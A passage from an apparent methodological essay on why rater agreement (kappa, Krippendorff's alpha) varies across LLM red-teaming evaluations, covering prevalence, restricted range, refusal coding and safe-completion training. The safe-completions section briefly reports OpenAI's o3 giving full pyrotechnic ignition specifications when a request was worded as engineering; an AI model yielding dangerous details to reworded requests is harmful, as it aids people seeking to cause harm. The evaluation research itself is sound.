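The formula assumes that the quality of measurement is constant and that raters' errors are independent. Thompson and Walter caution in the abstract of *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) that these assumptions may not hold. If some harmless answers look dangerous to everybody, the raters will raise false alarms together, and kappa will be higher than the formula predicts even though the labels are no more accurate. If one model's answers are harder to judge than another's, sensitivity and specificity will change along with prevalence.

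### Graded scales and restriction of range

On a five-point harm scale there is no single prevalence, but the same thing happens. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century, treats each rating as a true score plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E}$$

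$\sigma^2_T$ is the variance of the true scores across answers, and $\sigma^2_E$ is the variance of the raters' errors. If a model's answers cluster at one level, $\sigma^2_T$ shrinks and reliability falls, even though the raters' errors stay the same size. Psychologists call this restriction of range.

If the error variance is 0.5, a rater is typically off by about 0.7 of a grade. For a model whose true harm levels are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the true variance is 2 and reliability is 0.80. If 95 per cent of a second model's answers are at level 1 and the rest are at level 3, the true variance is 0.19 and reliability is 0.28. If the rest are at level 5 instead, the true variance is 0.76 and reliability is 0.60.

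The last two models give harmful answers equally often, but one scores more than twice as high because its harmful answers are worse. This difference in severity could explain part of the gap in alpha between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the same attack success rate. GPT-4o's answers received more than twice as many ratings of 4 and 5 as ratings of 2.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) connect this theory to commonly used coefficients in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*. Kappa weighted by squared distance estimates an intraclass correlation, so it is a reliability coefficient in the classical sense. It can therefore be close to 0 in a homogeneous population even when weighted agreement is as high as 0.85, which they regard as a simple explanation of the kappa paradox. In their own data, three experts sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart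 rate into normal, suspicious and pathological. Any two experts differed by a third of a category on average, and weighted kappa was 0.70, so about 70 per cent of the variation came from real differences between patients. If the same experts made errors of the same size on recordings with a quarter as much real variation between patients, weighted kappa would be about 0.37.

The yes/no formula is a special case of this ratio. Its denominator, $q(1-q)$, is the total variance of a yes/no label, and its numerator is the part of that variance due to the difference between harmful and harmless answers.

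Assuming that rating errors have a constant size is a simplification, because the scale has ends. Raters can only err upwards on a plainly harmless answer, and many will give it a 1. Errors may therefore be smaller on a very safe model's answers than on a mixed set, which would make reliability fall less. This doesn't apply to a model whose answers cluster at 3, because raters can err in either direction.

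### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

The word "paradox" became attached to kappa in 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti published a pair of articles under the title *High agreement but low kappa*. Their first paradox is the one described so far. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with 100 items and two raters:

| Both say yes | Raters split | Both say no | Observed agreement | Kappa |
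|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | -0.05 |

The last pair of raters agree more often than the other two pairs, but never on a "no". *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which two examiners judged 60 eyes to decide whether the animals were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, 52 of them "yes", and kappa was 0.18. The paper calculates that kappa would have been 0.77 if the 53 agreements had been split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same number of disagreements.

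The second paradox is that, at the same level of observed agreement, kappa is lower for raters who use the labels at similar rates than for raters who use them at different rates. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 items. If one says yes to 60 items and the other to 70, kappa is 0.13. If one says yes to 60 and the other to only 30, kappa is 0.26. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves this result for any set of unordered categories.

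Hayes and Krippendorff use the second paradox as part of their case for alpha over kappa. Alpha rises in the example above, from about 0.13 to 0.20, but only because the pooled labels become more even, going from 65 per cent "yes" to 45 per cent. This dependence on how evenly the labels are split is the first paradox, which affects alpha as much as kappa.

Statisticians had worked out the effect before Feinstein and Cicchetti made it famous. In 1979 Kraemer published a model that treated kappa as a property of the patient population as well as of the people making the diagnoses. Langenbucher, who studied the diagnosis of alcohol and drug problems, recounts that Kraemer and a group led by Grove (1981) concluded that kappa depends on how common the illness is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay constant. Thompson and Walter again stressed how strongly kappa depends on true prevalence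 in their 1988 reappraisal. None of them had to treat the effect as a paradox, because in a population model it follows from the definition of reliability.

### The argument that this is no defect

Some statisticians see nothing wrong with kappa falling when nearly every answer gets the same label. Vach titled a 2005 article *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*, and Vach and Gerke (2023) give the reasoning in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If two raters each say yes to half of the items, they could disagree on every one, so 80 per cent agreement is a good result. If each says yes to 90 per cent, they can disagree on at most 20 per cent, so 80 per cent agreement is the worst possible result. Raters who said yes at that rate without looking at the items would agree on about 82 per cent of them. Any reasonable measure therefore has to account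 for how often raters use each label, and Vach and Gerke consider the complaints about kappa exaggerated.

The AI judges in Khandelwal's study were in this position: given how often each of them voted "pass", they could not have agreed less.

Krippendorff defends alpha on the grounds that reliability data are supposed to show that raters can tell the items apart. In his account, alpha is 0 when raters cannot distinguish among the items, or when they assign labels as if drawing them at random from the pool. If nearly all the labels are the same, the data contain little information about whether the raters could have recognized a different kind of item. On this view, a panel that has called 99 answers harmless and split on one has not yet shown that it can recognize harm, and an alpha of 0 fairly describes its evidence.

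Thompson and Walter give a practical reason to take the low kappa seriously, which is that kappa is related to how far labelling errors distort a comparison between groups. With the raters in the table above, a model that is harmful 50 per cent of the time looks 81 per cent worse than one that is harmful 25 per cent of the time, when it is really twice as bad. If the true rates are 2 and 1 per cent, the first model is still twice as bad but looks only about 15 per cent worse. The same raters' labels are much less useful for telling these two models apart, and the lower kappa reflects this.

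Gwet accepts that a coefficient may depend on prevalence, but he objects that kappa goes to zero when a trait is very rare or very common. He argues that, by common sense, raters with high sensitivity and high specificity should have high reliability in both cases. In Moons and Vandervieren's account of the dispute, he also rejects the way kappa calculates chance agreement, because it treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure in a very homogeneous population. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, stays high at both extremes when raters are accurate.

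The two sides disagree partly because they want the coefficient to describe different things. Gwet wants it to describe the raters, and kappa fails to do so because it is 0.72 for two raters on one model's answers and 0.13 for the same raters on another's. Kraemer, Krippendorff and Vach want it to describe the labels on a particular set of items. For that purpose the low value is correct, because at 1 per cent prevalence about 85 per cent of the answers each rater flags are harmless. Kappa's defenders have the stronger argument about what reliability means. But a safety evaluator who compares alphas across models usually wants to know whether the raters struggled more with one model than with another, and cannot tell from the coefficient without also knowing the prevalence.

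The raters in the table would have a kappa of 0.13 on a model that gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time. Two raters who judge only 68 per cent of answers correctly would have the same kappa on a model that gives harmful answers half the time. Observed agreement distinguishes the two cases, because it is 90 per cent in the first and 56 per cent in the second.

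## Do refusals lower agreement, or does it depend on how they are coded?

One explanation for Claude Sonnet 3.5's low alpha is the narrow spread of a safe model's answers. Another, from Van Doren and Ford, is that Claude had a "higher rate of default refusals", not that raters disagreed about whether its answers were harmless. Their evidence was that more than half of the disagreements about Claude were between a rater who had flagged a default refusal and one who had given an ordinary 1.

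However, both of those raters gave the answer a 1 on the harm scale, so their difference cannot lower alpha unless the researchers counted a refusal as a separate grade. The explanation therefore holds only if Claude refused more than the other models and the researchers kept refusals apart from other harmless answers when they calculated alpha. The published counts show that Claude did not refuse more than the other models, but they don't show whether the researchers calculated alpha that way.

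### Which models refused most

Ford and colleagues give the counts for all eight models and separate default refusals from the other ratings of 1. The percentages below come from those counts, and the alphas are from the same study.

| Rated model | Default refusal | Other ratings of 1 | Ratings of 2 | Ratings of 3 to 5 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 0.936 |
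| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 26.1% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 0.912 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 30.2% | 7.8% | 30.9% | 0.862 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 35.5% | 9.0% | 53.4% | 0.691 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 44.3% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 0.620 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 79.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 0.360 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 76.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 0.280 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73.0% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 0.276 |

The three models that refused most have the three highest alphas, and GPT-4o, which had by far the most default refusals, has the highest. GPT-5 has the lowest alpha in the study, but raters flagged a default refusal in only 33 of its 8,712 ratings, so refusals cannot explain its low alpha.

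By the study's own figures, the Claude models did not have the highest refusal rate in either round of rating, although they are described in the text as having the highest in both. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came third of four in the first round, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 119 refusal flags in the second, compared with 3,481 for Qwen Omni. In a regression in the same appendix, every other model was also significantly less likely than GPT-4o to refuse.

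The three models with the lowest alphas also have a restricted range of ratings. More than 70 per cent of their ratings are for answers that engaged with the prompt and did no harm, and the exceptions are often mild. Ratings of 2 made up 46 per cent of the ratings above 1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 52 per cent for GPT-5 and 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 21 per cent for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's answers were easier to tell apart because they tended to be either flat refusals or clearly harmful content, such as working instructions for a crime, and raters will seldom confuse the two. When the prompt included an image, the regression estimated an 83 per cent chance of a default refusal, and the attack success rate was 9 per cent. For text-only prompts, the figures were 40 per cent and 30 per cent.

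### Separating spread from disagreement

The rating counts also allow a rough estimate of how much the raters disagreed about each model, apart from how widely its answers were spread. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, shows that alpha with interval distances is one minus the variance of raters' errors divided by the total variance of the ratings. The error variance is therefore

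$$\sigma^2_E = \sigma^2_{\text{total}}\,(1 - \alpha)$$

The ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers average 1.21, with a variance of 0.52. Van Doren and Ford published an alpha of 0.534, so disagreement between raters accounts for $0.52 \times (1 - 0.534) = 0.24$ of that variance. The remaining 0.28 is variation between answers.

| Rated model | Variance of ratings | Alpha (Van Doren and Ford) | Rater disagreement | Variation between answers |
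|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.534 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 1.24 | 0.818 | 0.23 | 1.02 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 2.17 | 0.794 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.59 | 0.689 | 0.80 | 1.78 |

The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published counts and alphas; the researchers did not report them. By this estimate, the raters disagreed about as much over Claude as over GPT-4o, and more than three times as much over Pixtral 12B. Pixtral 12B still got a higher alpha than Claude because the ratings of its answers covered the whole scale.

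Almost all of the gap in alpha between Claude and GPT-4o then comes from differences in the spread of their answers. If Claude's answers had differed from one another as much as GPT-4o's did, and the raters had made the same errors, Claude's alpha would have been $1.02/(1.02 + 0.24) = 0.81$, compared with GPT-4o's actual 0.818. If the raters had instead disagreed about Claude as much as they did about Pixtral 12B, Claude's alpha would have been about 0.26.

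The estimate assumes that alpha was calculated with interval distances, but Van Doren and Ford do not say which distance metric they used. If the interval alphas were 0.1 higher or lower than the published ones, disagreement would range from 0.19 to 0.29 for Claude, from 0.10 to 0.35 for GPT-4o and from 0.55 to 1.06 for Pixtral 12B. "About equal" therefore describes Claude and GPT-4o only loosely, but Pixtral's disagreement would still be well above both.

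The second set of alphas, from Ford and colleagues, poses a larger difficulty. With these alphas and the same variances, the formula gives a disagreement of 0.37 for Claude, nearly five times the 0.08 for GPT-4o. This calculation is valid only if the later alphas describe the same five grades as the earlier ones, and there are reasons to think they do not.

### Refusal as the bottom of the scale or as a separate grade

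A researcher can code a default refusal as a 1, like any other harmless answer, or give it a separate grade below 1. The choice doesn't affect the attack success rate, because neither kind of answer is harmful, but it can change alpha a lot. Whether alpha rises or falls depends on the model. If raters recognize refusals easily, alpha may rise because the separate grade gives them one more distinction to agree on. If they can't tell a refusal from a harmless reply, the extra grade mostly adds disagreement.

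The changes between the two publications fit this pattern. Pixtral 12B had hardly any refusals, and its alpha barely changed. GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus had many refusals, and their alphas rose, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's alpha fell by nearly half.

Exact agreement on Claude's answers supports the same conclusion. The reported 64.5 per cent is too low for the 1-to-5 scale, but if refusal counts as a sixth grade, it is slightly above the roughly 60 per cent expected by chance.

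The ratings also suggest that the raters could hardly tell which of Claude's harmless answers were default refusals. 64.5 per cent of the pairs of ratings matched, so 35.5 per cent did not. According to Van Doren and Ford, in more than half of the mismatches one rater flagged a refusal and the other gave an ordinary 1, which amounts to at least 18 per cent of all pairs. If raters had assigned the same number of flags at random among the answers they rated 1, the figure would have been between 19 and 22 per cent.

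We can check whether such confusion is enough to produce the later alpha. With ordinal distances, the disagreement expected by chance in a large sample is proportional to

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^3$$

where $p_c$ is the share of ratings in grade $c$. For Claude this is 0.287 with refusals coded as 1 and 0.551 with refusals as a separate grade. Suppose that the refusal flags had nothing to do with which answer the rater was reading. Separating them would then increase the total variation without adding any real differences between answers, and alpha would fall to

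$$0.534 \times \frac{0.287}{0.551} = 0.278$$

The published figure is 0.280.

For GPT-4o, coding refusals separately can raise an ordinal alpha in two ways. It adds a distinction between flat refusals and everything else, which raters could presumably make easily. It also changes the weight of the remaining disagreements, because the ordinal distance between two grades depends on how many ratings lie between them. Once 7,445 refusals move out of grade 1, a disagreement between an ordinary 1 and a 2 weighs about a fifteenth as much as before.

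Interval distances would not explain the published alpha of 0.936 as well. Scoring refusals as 0 cannot reduce the measured error on GPT-4o's answers, and it raises the variance of the ratings only from 1.24 to 2.09, so alpha could reach at most 0.89.

Coding refusals separately, with ordinal distances, may therefore well explain the change, but neither publication confirms it. Ford and colleagues also give some evidence against it, listing among their limitations that refusal is "embedded within the lowest category" of the harm scale. The attack success rates for the same models differ by a point or two between the publications, so the team may have changed some other part of how it processed the ratings. The close match for Claude could be a coincidence.

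If the candidate explanation is right, Van Doren and Ford's account fits the later alpha (0.280) better than the one they were explaining (0.534). Raters did disagree about Claude's refusals, but that disagreement would have affected only the later alpha. Claude's low alpha would then have come from a narrow spread of harm in the earlier publication and largely from confusion over refusals in the later one. Neither result would show that raters had unusual trouble judging harm.

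### Why raters might confuse refusals

Refusal is usually easier to judge than harm. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.74 to 0.82 for whether an answer was an explicit refusal, but 0.16 to 0.50 for a five-point scale. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compares an automated judge with human labels on two samples of 100 answers each. Kappa was 0.79 for whether the model had refused and 0.68 for whether the answer was harmful.

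Two annotators for *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted 100 answers into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and agreed on all of them. On the 77 non-compliant answers, they agreed 97.4 per cent of the time on whether the refusal was explicit (kappa 0.82).

The difficult cases are answers in which the model declines and then helps a little. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which tests whether models refuse too readily. They disagreed on roughly 11 per cent of the answers, typically ones in which the model asked the user to clarify the request, or stated a limitation and then offered partial help. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, matched the human label on 96.3 per cent of the answers where all three people agreed, and matched the majority label on 89.5 per cent of the full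 set.

Raters in Van Doren and Ford's evaluation had to flag cases where the model "declined to engage with the prompt in any way". "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" clearly qualifies. A polite refusal with two paragraphs on why the request is dangerous qualifies only if the rater doesn't count an explanation as engagement. If Claude often refused this way, raters could have agreed that it had done no harm but disagreed about which answers to flag.

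Other researchers avoid the problem by giving such answers their own label. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers to harmful programming requests into four groups: the model is unwilling or unable to answer, refuses but gives harmless information, answers with a warning, or complies directly. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which 1 means the model declines or steers the conversation elsewhere and 2 means it gives a restrained reply that doesn't address the request. Only scores of 3 and above count as harmful. If one rater gives an answer a 1 and another gives it a 2, they disagree about its style, but the harm rate stays the same.

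### The research team's three-level scale

*Rewarding Responsible Restraint* (Bruccoleri, Ford and Van Doren, 2025), a follow-up to the two red-teaming studies posted on the website of the data company Appen, recoded the 47,408 ratings from the first round into three levels. A harmful answer scores 0, a default refusal 0.5, and a refusal that gives ethical reasons 1. *Half Is Heroic* (Bruccoleri, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, described the idea as a way of rewarding models for "responsible restraint".

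Alpha with ordinal distances was about 0.65 on this scale, compared with 0.799 for the original harm ratings over all four models. The same people made the same judgments, and only the coding differed. The post also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.97, which it calls excellent, but that figure is the reliability of the whole panel's average rating. By the standard formula, averaging seventeen raters whose individual reliability is 0.65 gives about 0.97, so the figure is higher than alpha because of the panel's size, not because individual raters agreed more.

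The recoding also changes which model's ratings vary more. On the harm scale, GPT-4o's variance was more than twice Claude's, but if we treat every harmless answer without a refusal flag as a 1, GPT-4o's variance is 0.093 and Claude's is 0.110. Most of GPT-4o's ratings are now at 0.5, the middle of the scale, while Claude's few harmful answers are at the opposite end from its many harmless ones. An evaluator comparing agreement on the two models could get quite different results from the two scales.

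The original raters recorded a harm grade and a refusal flag, but not whether the model had reasoned about ethics. A grade of 1 with no refusal flag could be a thoughtful refusal, a harmless answer to a softened version of the request, or a reply that missed the point. Unless somebody went back to the answers, the recoding must have put all of these in the top level, as ethical reasoning. The alpha of 0.65 therefore gives little support to the post's conclusion that people can reliably recognize responsible restraint.

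### Safe completions

How default refusals are coded matters less as developers train their models to refuse less bluntly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to decide from the user's request whether to comply fully or refuse outright. In safe-completion training, it judges the model's answer instead.

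The method has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless question, high-level guidance without operational detail when the topic is restricted, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards each answer with the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

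Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. A severely unsafe answer has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because $h$ is low. A careful partial answer can score well on both, so training pushes the model toward such answers.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with two requests for the same details of how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, gave full specifications when the request was worded like an engineering problem, but said only that it could not help when the wording was slightly more suspicious. A harm rater would probably put those two answers at opposite ends of the scale. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for the engineering version, but named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

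Human ratings show how this narrows the spread of scores. Yuan and colleagues had three to five reviewers rate the safety of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). The average rose from 2.46 for o3 to 2.59 for GPT-5, and the share of clearly unsafe ratings fell by half. Reviewers rated the two models side by side, so each model should have the same number of ratings. If so, the published standard errors imply that the variance fell by about 29 per cent. In a controlled comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training, the variance fell by about 17 per cent.

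A drop of that size can change whether ratings are judged reliable. Suppose alpha was 0.70 for o3's answers and reviewers made errors of the same size on GPT-5's. Errors would then account for 42 per cent of GPT-5's smaller variance, compared with 30 per cent of o3's, and alpha for GPT-5 would be 0.58. By Krippendorff's convention, a researcher could draw tentative conclusions from the o3 ratings but would have to discard the GPT-5 ratings.

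The unsafe answers that remained were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader judged 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. In Ford and colleagues' counts, ratings of 4 and 5 similarly fell from 9.4 per cent for GPT-4o to 5.5 per cent for GPT-5, while ratings of 2 rose from 4.0 to 13.9 per cent. Those two models differ in much more than safety training, so safe completions may explain only part of the change. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research beyond OpenAI on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

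GPT-5's low alpha reflects rater disagreement as well as spread. The model had almost no default refusals, so their coding hardly affects its alpha and does not complicate the variance formula. Its ratings have a variance of 0.81, so an alpha of 0.276 implies a rater disagreement of about 0.59, more than twice the 0.23 estimated for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was rated by a new panel, but that panel does not seem to have been less consistent in general. Its estimated disagreement on Pixtral Large is 0.86, close to the old panel's 0.80 on Pixtral 12B. If the new panel had disagreed about GPT-5 only as much as the old panel did about GPT-4o, GPT-5's alpha would have been about 0.50.

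## When do raters really disagree more about one model's answers?

Raters really disagree more about one model's answers than another's when their grades differ more often or lie further apart on the scale. Rare labels can lower alpha even when neither happens. If alpha is low but the grades rarely differ, and only slightly when they do, the cause is probably rare labels rather than real disagreement.

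Like the variance estimates, this test shows that raters disagreed more about Pixtral 12B than about GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.5. If exact agreement in the eight-model study by Ford and colleagues is the share of matching pairs, two raters gave different grades to Pixtral's answers 54 per cent of the time and to GPT-4o's 21 per cent of the time. For the harm in Claude's answers, the figure is at most about 21 per cent.

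Raters gave GPT-5's answers different grades 38 per cent of the time, and there were too few refusals to explain this. The disagreement was probably mild, since Ford and colleagues report that it was mostly between neighbouring grades. This pattern fits the published alpha of 0.276 only if they used ordinal distances, as they did in their later study of English- and Spanish-speaking raters. If every mismatch had been between a 1 and a 2, ordinal alpha would have been 0.27 and interval alpha 0.76. The estimate of 0.59 for GPT-5's rater disagreement assumes interval distances, so it is probably too high. If raters differed by one grade 38 per cent of the time, the estimate would be only about 0.19, no more than the estimate for GPT-4o.

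One low alpha in the later study seems to reflect the rarity of some labels more than real disagreement. In one condition, the nine Spanish-speaking raters gave the same grade 82 per cent of the time, but alpha was 0.321. When they disagreed, their grades were mostly one step apart.

### Partial answers and degrees of harm

Some answers mix harmless and harmful material by complying in part, hedging their help, or attaching a warning to usable instructions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had three members of their team sort 1,000 answers to harmful programming requests into their four levels. After discussing the labels and choosing examples, the three reached an alpha of 0.95. Many of the remaining disagreements arose because a labeller had missed a brief warning inside a long answer and recorded direct compliance. Such disagreements should disappear when the labeller rereads the answer. Two raters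 really disagree if both have read the warning and still differ over whether it makes the answer less harmful.

The five-point harm scale is little help to raters in such cases. A 1 means no harm or negative impact and a 2 means "minor, negligible impact", so two careful raters could easily differ over general advice that might help a criminal slightly. GPT-5's training pushes it toward partial answers, which may be why its raters so often disagreed by one step. This is an inference, because the published charts sort disagreements by grade, not by type of answer.

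Raters can also agree that an answer is harmful but differ over how harmful it is. Van Doren and Ford report that more than 20 per cent of the disagreement about Pixtral 12B was at the high end of the scale, which they attribute to raters perceiving severe harm inconsistently. The definitions of 4 and 5 also overlap, since a 4 means significant harm with long-lasting consequences and a 5 means severe harm that may be irreversible or "highly damaging".

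The 20 per cent may cover only disagreements between 4 and 5, or all disagreements among the top three grades. If raters had assigned Pixtral's grades at random, about 9 per cent of mismatches would have been between 4 and 5, and about 24 per cent among the top three. Only the narrower reading would make the 20 per cent evidence that raters had particular trouble grading severe harm. On either reading, raters had more opportunity for such disputes with Pixtral, because 38 per cent of its ratings were 4s or 5s, compared with 3 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.5's.

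Ford and colleagues also report that ratings more than one step apart were more common for the two Pixtral models than for the Claude models or GPT-5. Disagreements between a 1 and a 2 affect the attack success rate, unlike those between a 4 and a 5.

### Three psychiatrists

The best evidence of principled disagreement comes from mental health research. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answer 90 invented messages from users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them.

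Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes and then rated all 360 answers independently, without knowing which model had written them. They gave each answer eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), two for safety and six for quality. The researchers later interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight questions. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. It was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI model and when to seek professional help. Alpha for that question was -0.203.

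Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement by mean absolute deviation, which is roughly how many points a typical rater's score lay from the panel's average. It was 0.598 for answers about suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points (95 per cent interval 0.024 to 0.256). Suicide and self-harm made up a fifth of the answers but seven of the ten most disputed. Answers about hallucinations had a slightly higher deviation than either, at 0.602, although Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm in their abstract as the categories with the most divergence.

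Much of the disagreement ran in one direction. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in only 15 per cent. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. In the interviews, C explained that a high grade required the model to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A rater repeatedly taking the same side for a reason they can state is the clearest sign of principled disagreement, because careless errors would fall on both sides.

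Jafari and colleagues argue that further calibration could resolve such differences only by making a psychiatrist abandon a considered view. That is plausible, but the rubric probably contributed to the disagreement. It required a "clear role statement" for a 4, which is close to C's standard. It defined a 2 as both lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer that only lacked a disclaimer fitted no grade.

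C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm questions imply that C considered the answers safer than the other two raters did, because a 5 for severity meant no foreseeable harm. This contradicts the paper's interpretation that C scored high because C believed the answers were more dangerous.

### Restricted variance in the psychiatrists' ratings

The psychiatrists' low reliability could also come partly from a narrow spread of answers. Their average scores for severity of harm ranged from 3.94 to 4.73, so most answers were near the safe end of the scale. Comparing reliability with the distance between raters helps separate the two causes. The distances below are averages of the published figures for the four models.

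| Question | Mean absolute deviation | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.77 | 0.087 |
| Empathy | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.256 |
| Severity of harm | 0.48 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 0.44 | 0.204 |

The psychiatrists' ratings were as close on severity of harm as on relevance, but their reliability was lower for severity. This suggests that the answers differed less from one another in severity than in relevance. Empathy and correctness had the same intraclass correlation, although the psychiatrists' ratings were much further apart on empathy.

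By a rough calculation, the harm scores' deviation of 0.48 corresponds to an error variance of about 0.5. If the answers had been spread evenly from 1 to 5, as in the earlier example of restricted range, errors of that size would have given an intraclass correlation of about 0.8. The same calculation for boundaries gives only about 0.6. The low reliability of the harm scores may therefore come largely from the answers being safe, which left little variation in harm to measure, but the raters did disagree about boundaries.

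Alpha for boundaries was negative because ratings of the same answer differed more than ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Two ratings of the same answer always came from different psychiatrists, and one was often C, who scored nearly everything low. Random pairs sometimes contained two of C's ratings, which matched. This can make alpha negative even if the psychiatrists did not rank the answers in opposite orders. Some models in the delusion study also had negative alphas although their raters mostly agreed, so a negative alpha alone does not show whether raters differed substantially.

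Absolute disagreement differed little between the four models overall, from 0.502 for Llama 3.2 to 0.546 for Grok-4. The differences were larger on individual questions. GPT-5 had the least disagreement on severity of harm (0.370) and the most on boundaries (0.921). C gave almost every answer a 2 on boundaries, so disagreement was largest for the answers that A and B scored highest. Measured disagreement can therefore be higher for a model because two of the three raters think its answers are better. For example, the mean absolute deviation is 0.44 for scores of 3, 3 and 2, and 0.89 for scores of 4, 4 and 2.

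### Standards that move with the rate of harm

Raters may also change their standards when harm becomes rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Later groups did the same even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or offered them money to be consistent after telling them to be. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer shades blue.

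The effect also appeared in more complex judgments. Participants judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats as threatening faces became rarer, and rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rarer. The proposal task is closest to harm labelling because participants had to make a moral judgment about a text.

Research on visual search has found the opposite. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people looking for a target in an image miss it more often when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent when targets became rare and nothing else changed. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant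 to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the combined estimate may be too high.

For a model that seldom does harm, the two effects would lead to opposite errors. Raters who widen their idea of harm will flag more odd but harmless answers, while raters who come to expect harmless answers will miss more of the harmful ones. The second shift could even raise agreement. The two raters who catch 90 per cent of harmful answers and pass 95 per cent of harmless ones have a kappa of 0.13 when 1 per cent of answers are harmful. If both become more reluctant to flag answers, catching only 60 per cent of harmful ones but passing 99 per cent of harmless ones, kappa rises to 0.22. If both become stricter, catching 95 per cent and passing 90 per cent, it falls to 0.07.

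Feedback seems to influence which way people's standards move. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts toward missing targets in studies that told people after each trial whether they were right. They also describe classification experiments in which people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. Results from applied tasks are less consistent. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts distinguished cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback made both groups more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells, but neither group's standard shifted significantly without it. Harm raters seldom get this kind of feedback because they seldom have an answer key, so they are more likely to widen their idea of harm, or leave it unchanged, than to start missing harm.

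The evidence for these effects comes from dots, faces, research proposals and image searches, so applying either one to harm labels is an inference. The effects are also a weak explanation for differences between models within one panel. If raters see several models' answers mixed together without knowing which model wrote which, their standards should shift with the overall rate of harm, and for every model at once. The two panels in the eight-model study also encountered harm at similar rates, with 33 and 34 per cent of their ratings above 1. The effects are a more plausible explanation when a panel rates one very safe model on its own. An evaluator could test for them by placing the same answers in a mostly harmless batch and a more harmful one, then checking whether the labels change.

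### Apologies and automated judges

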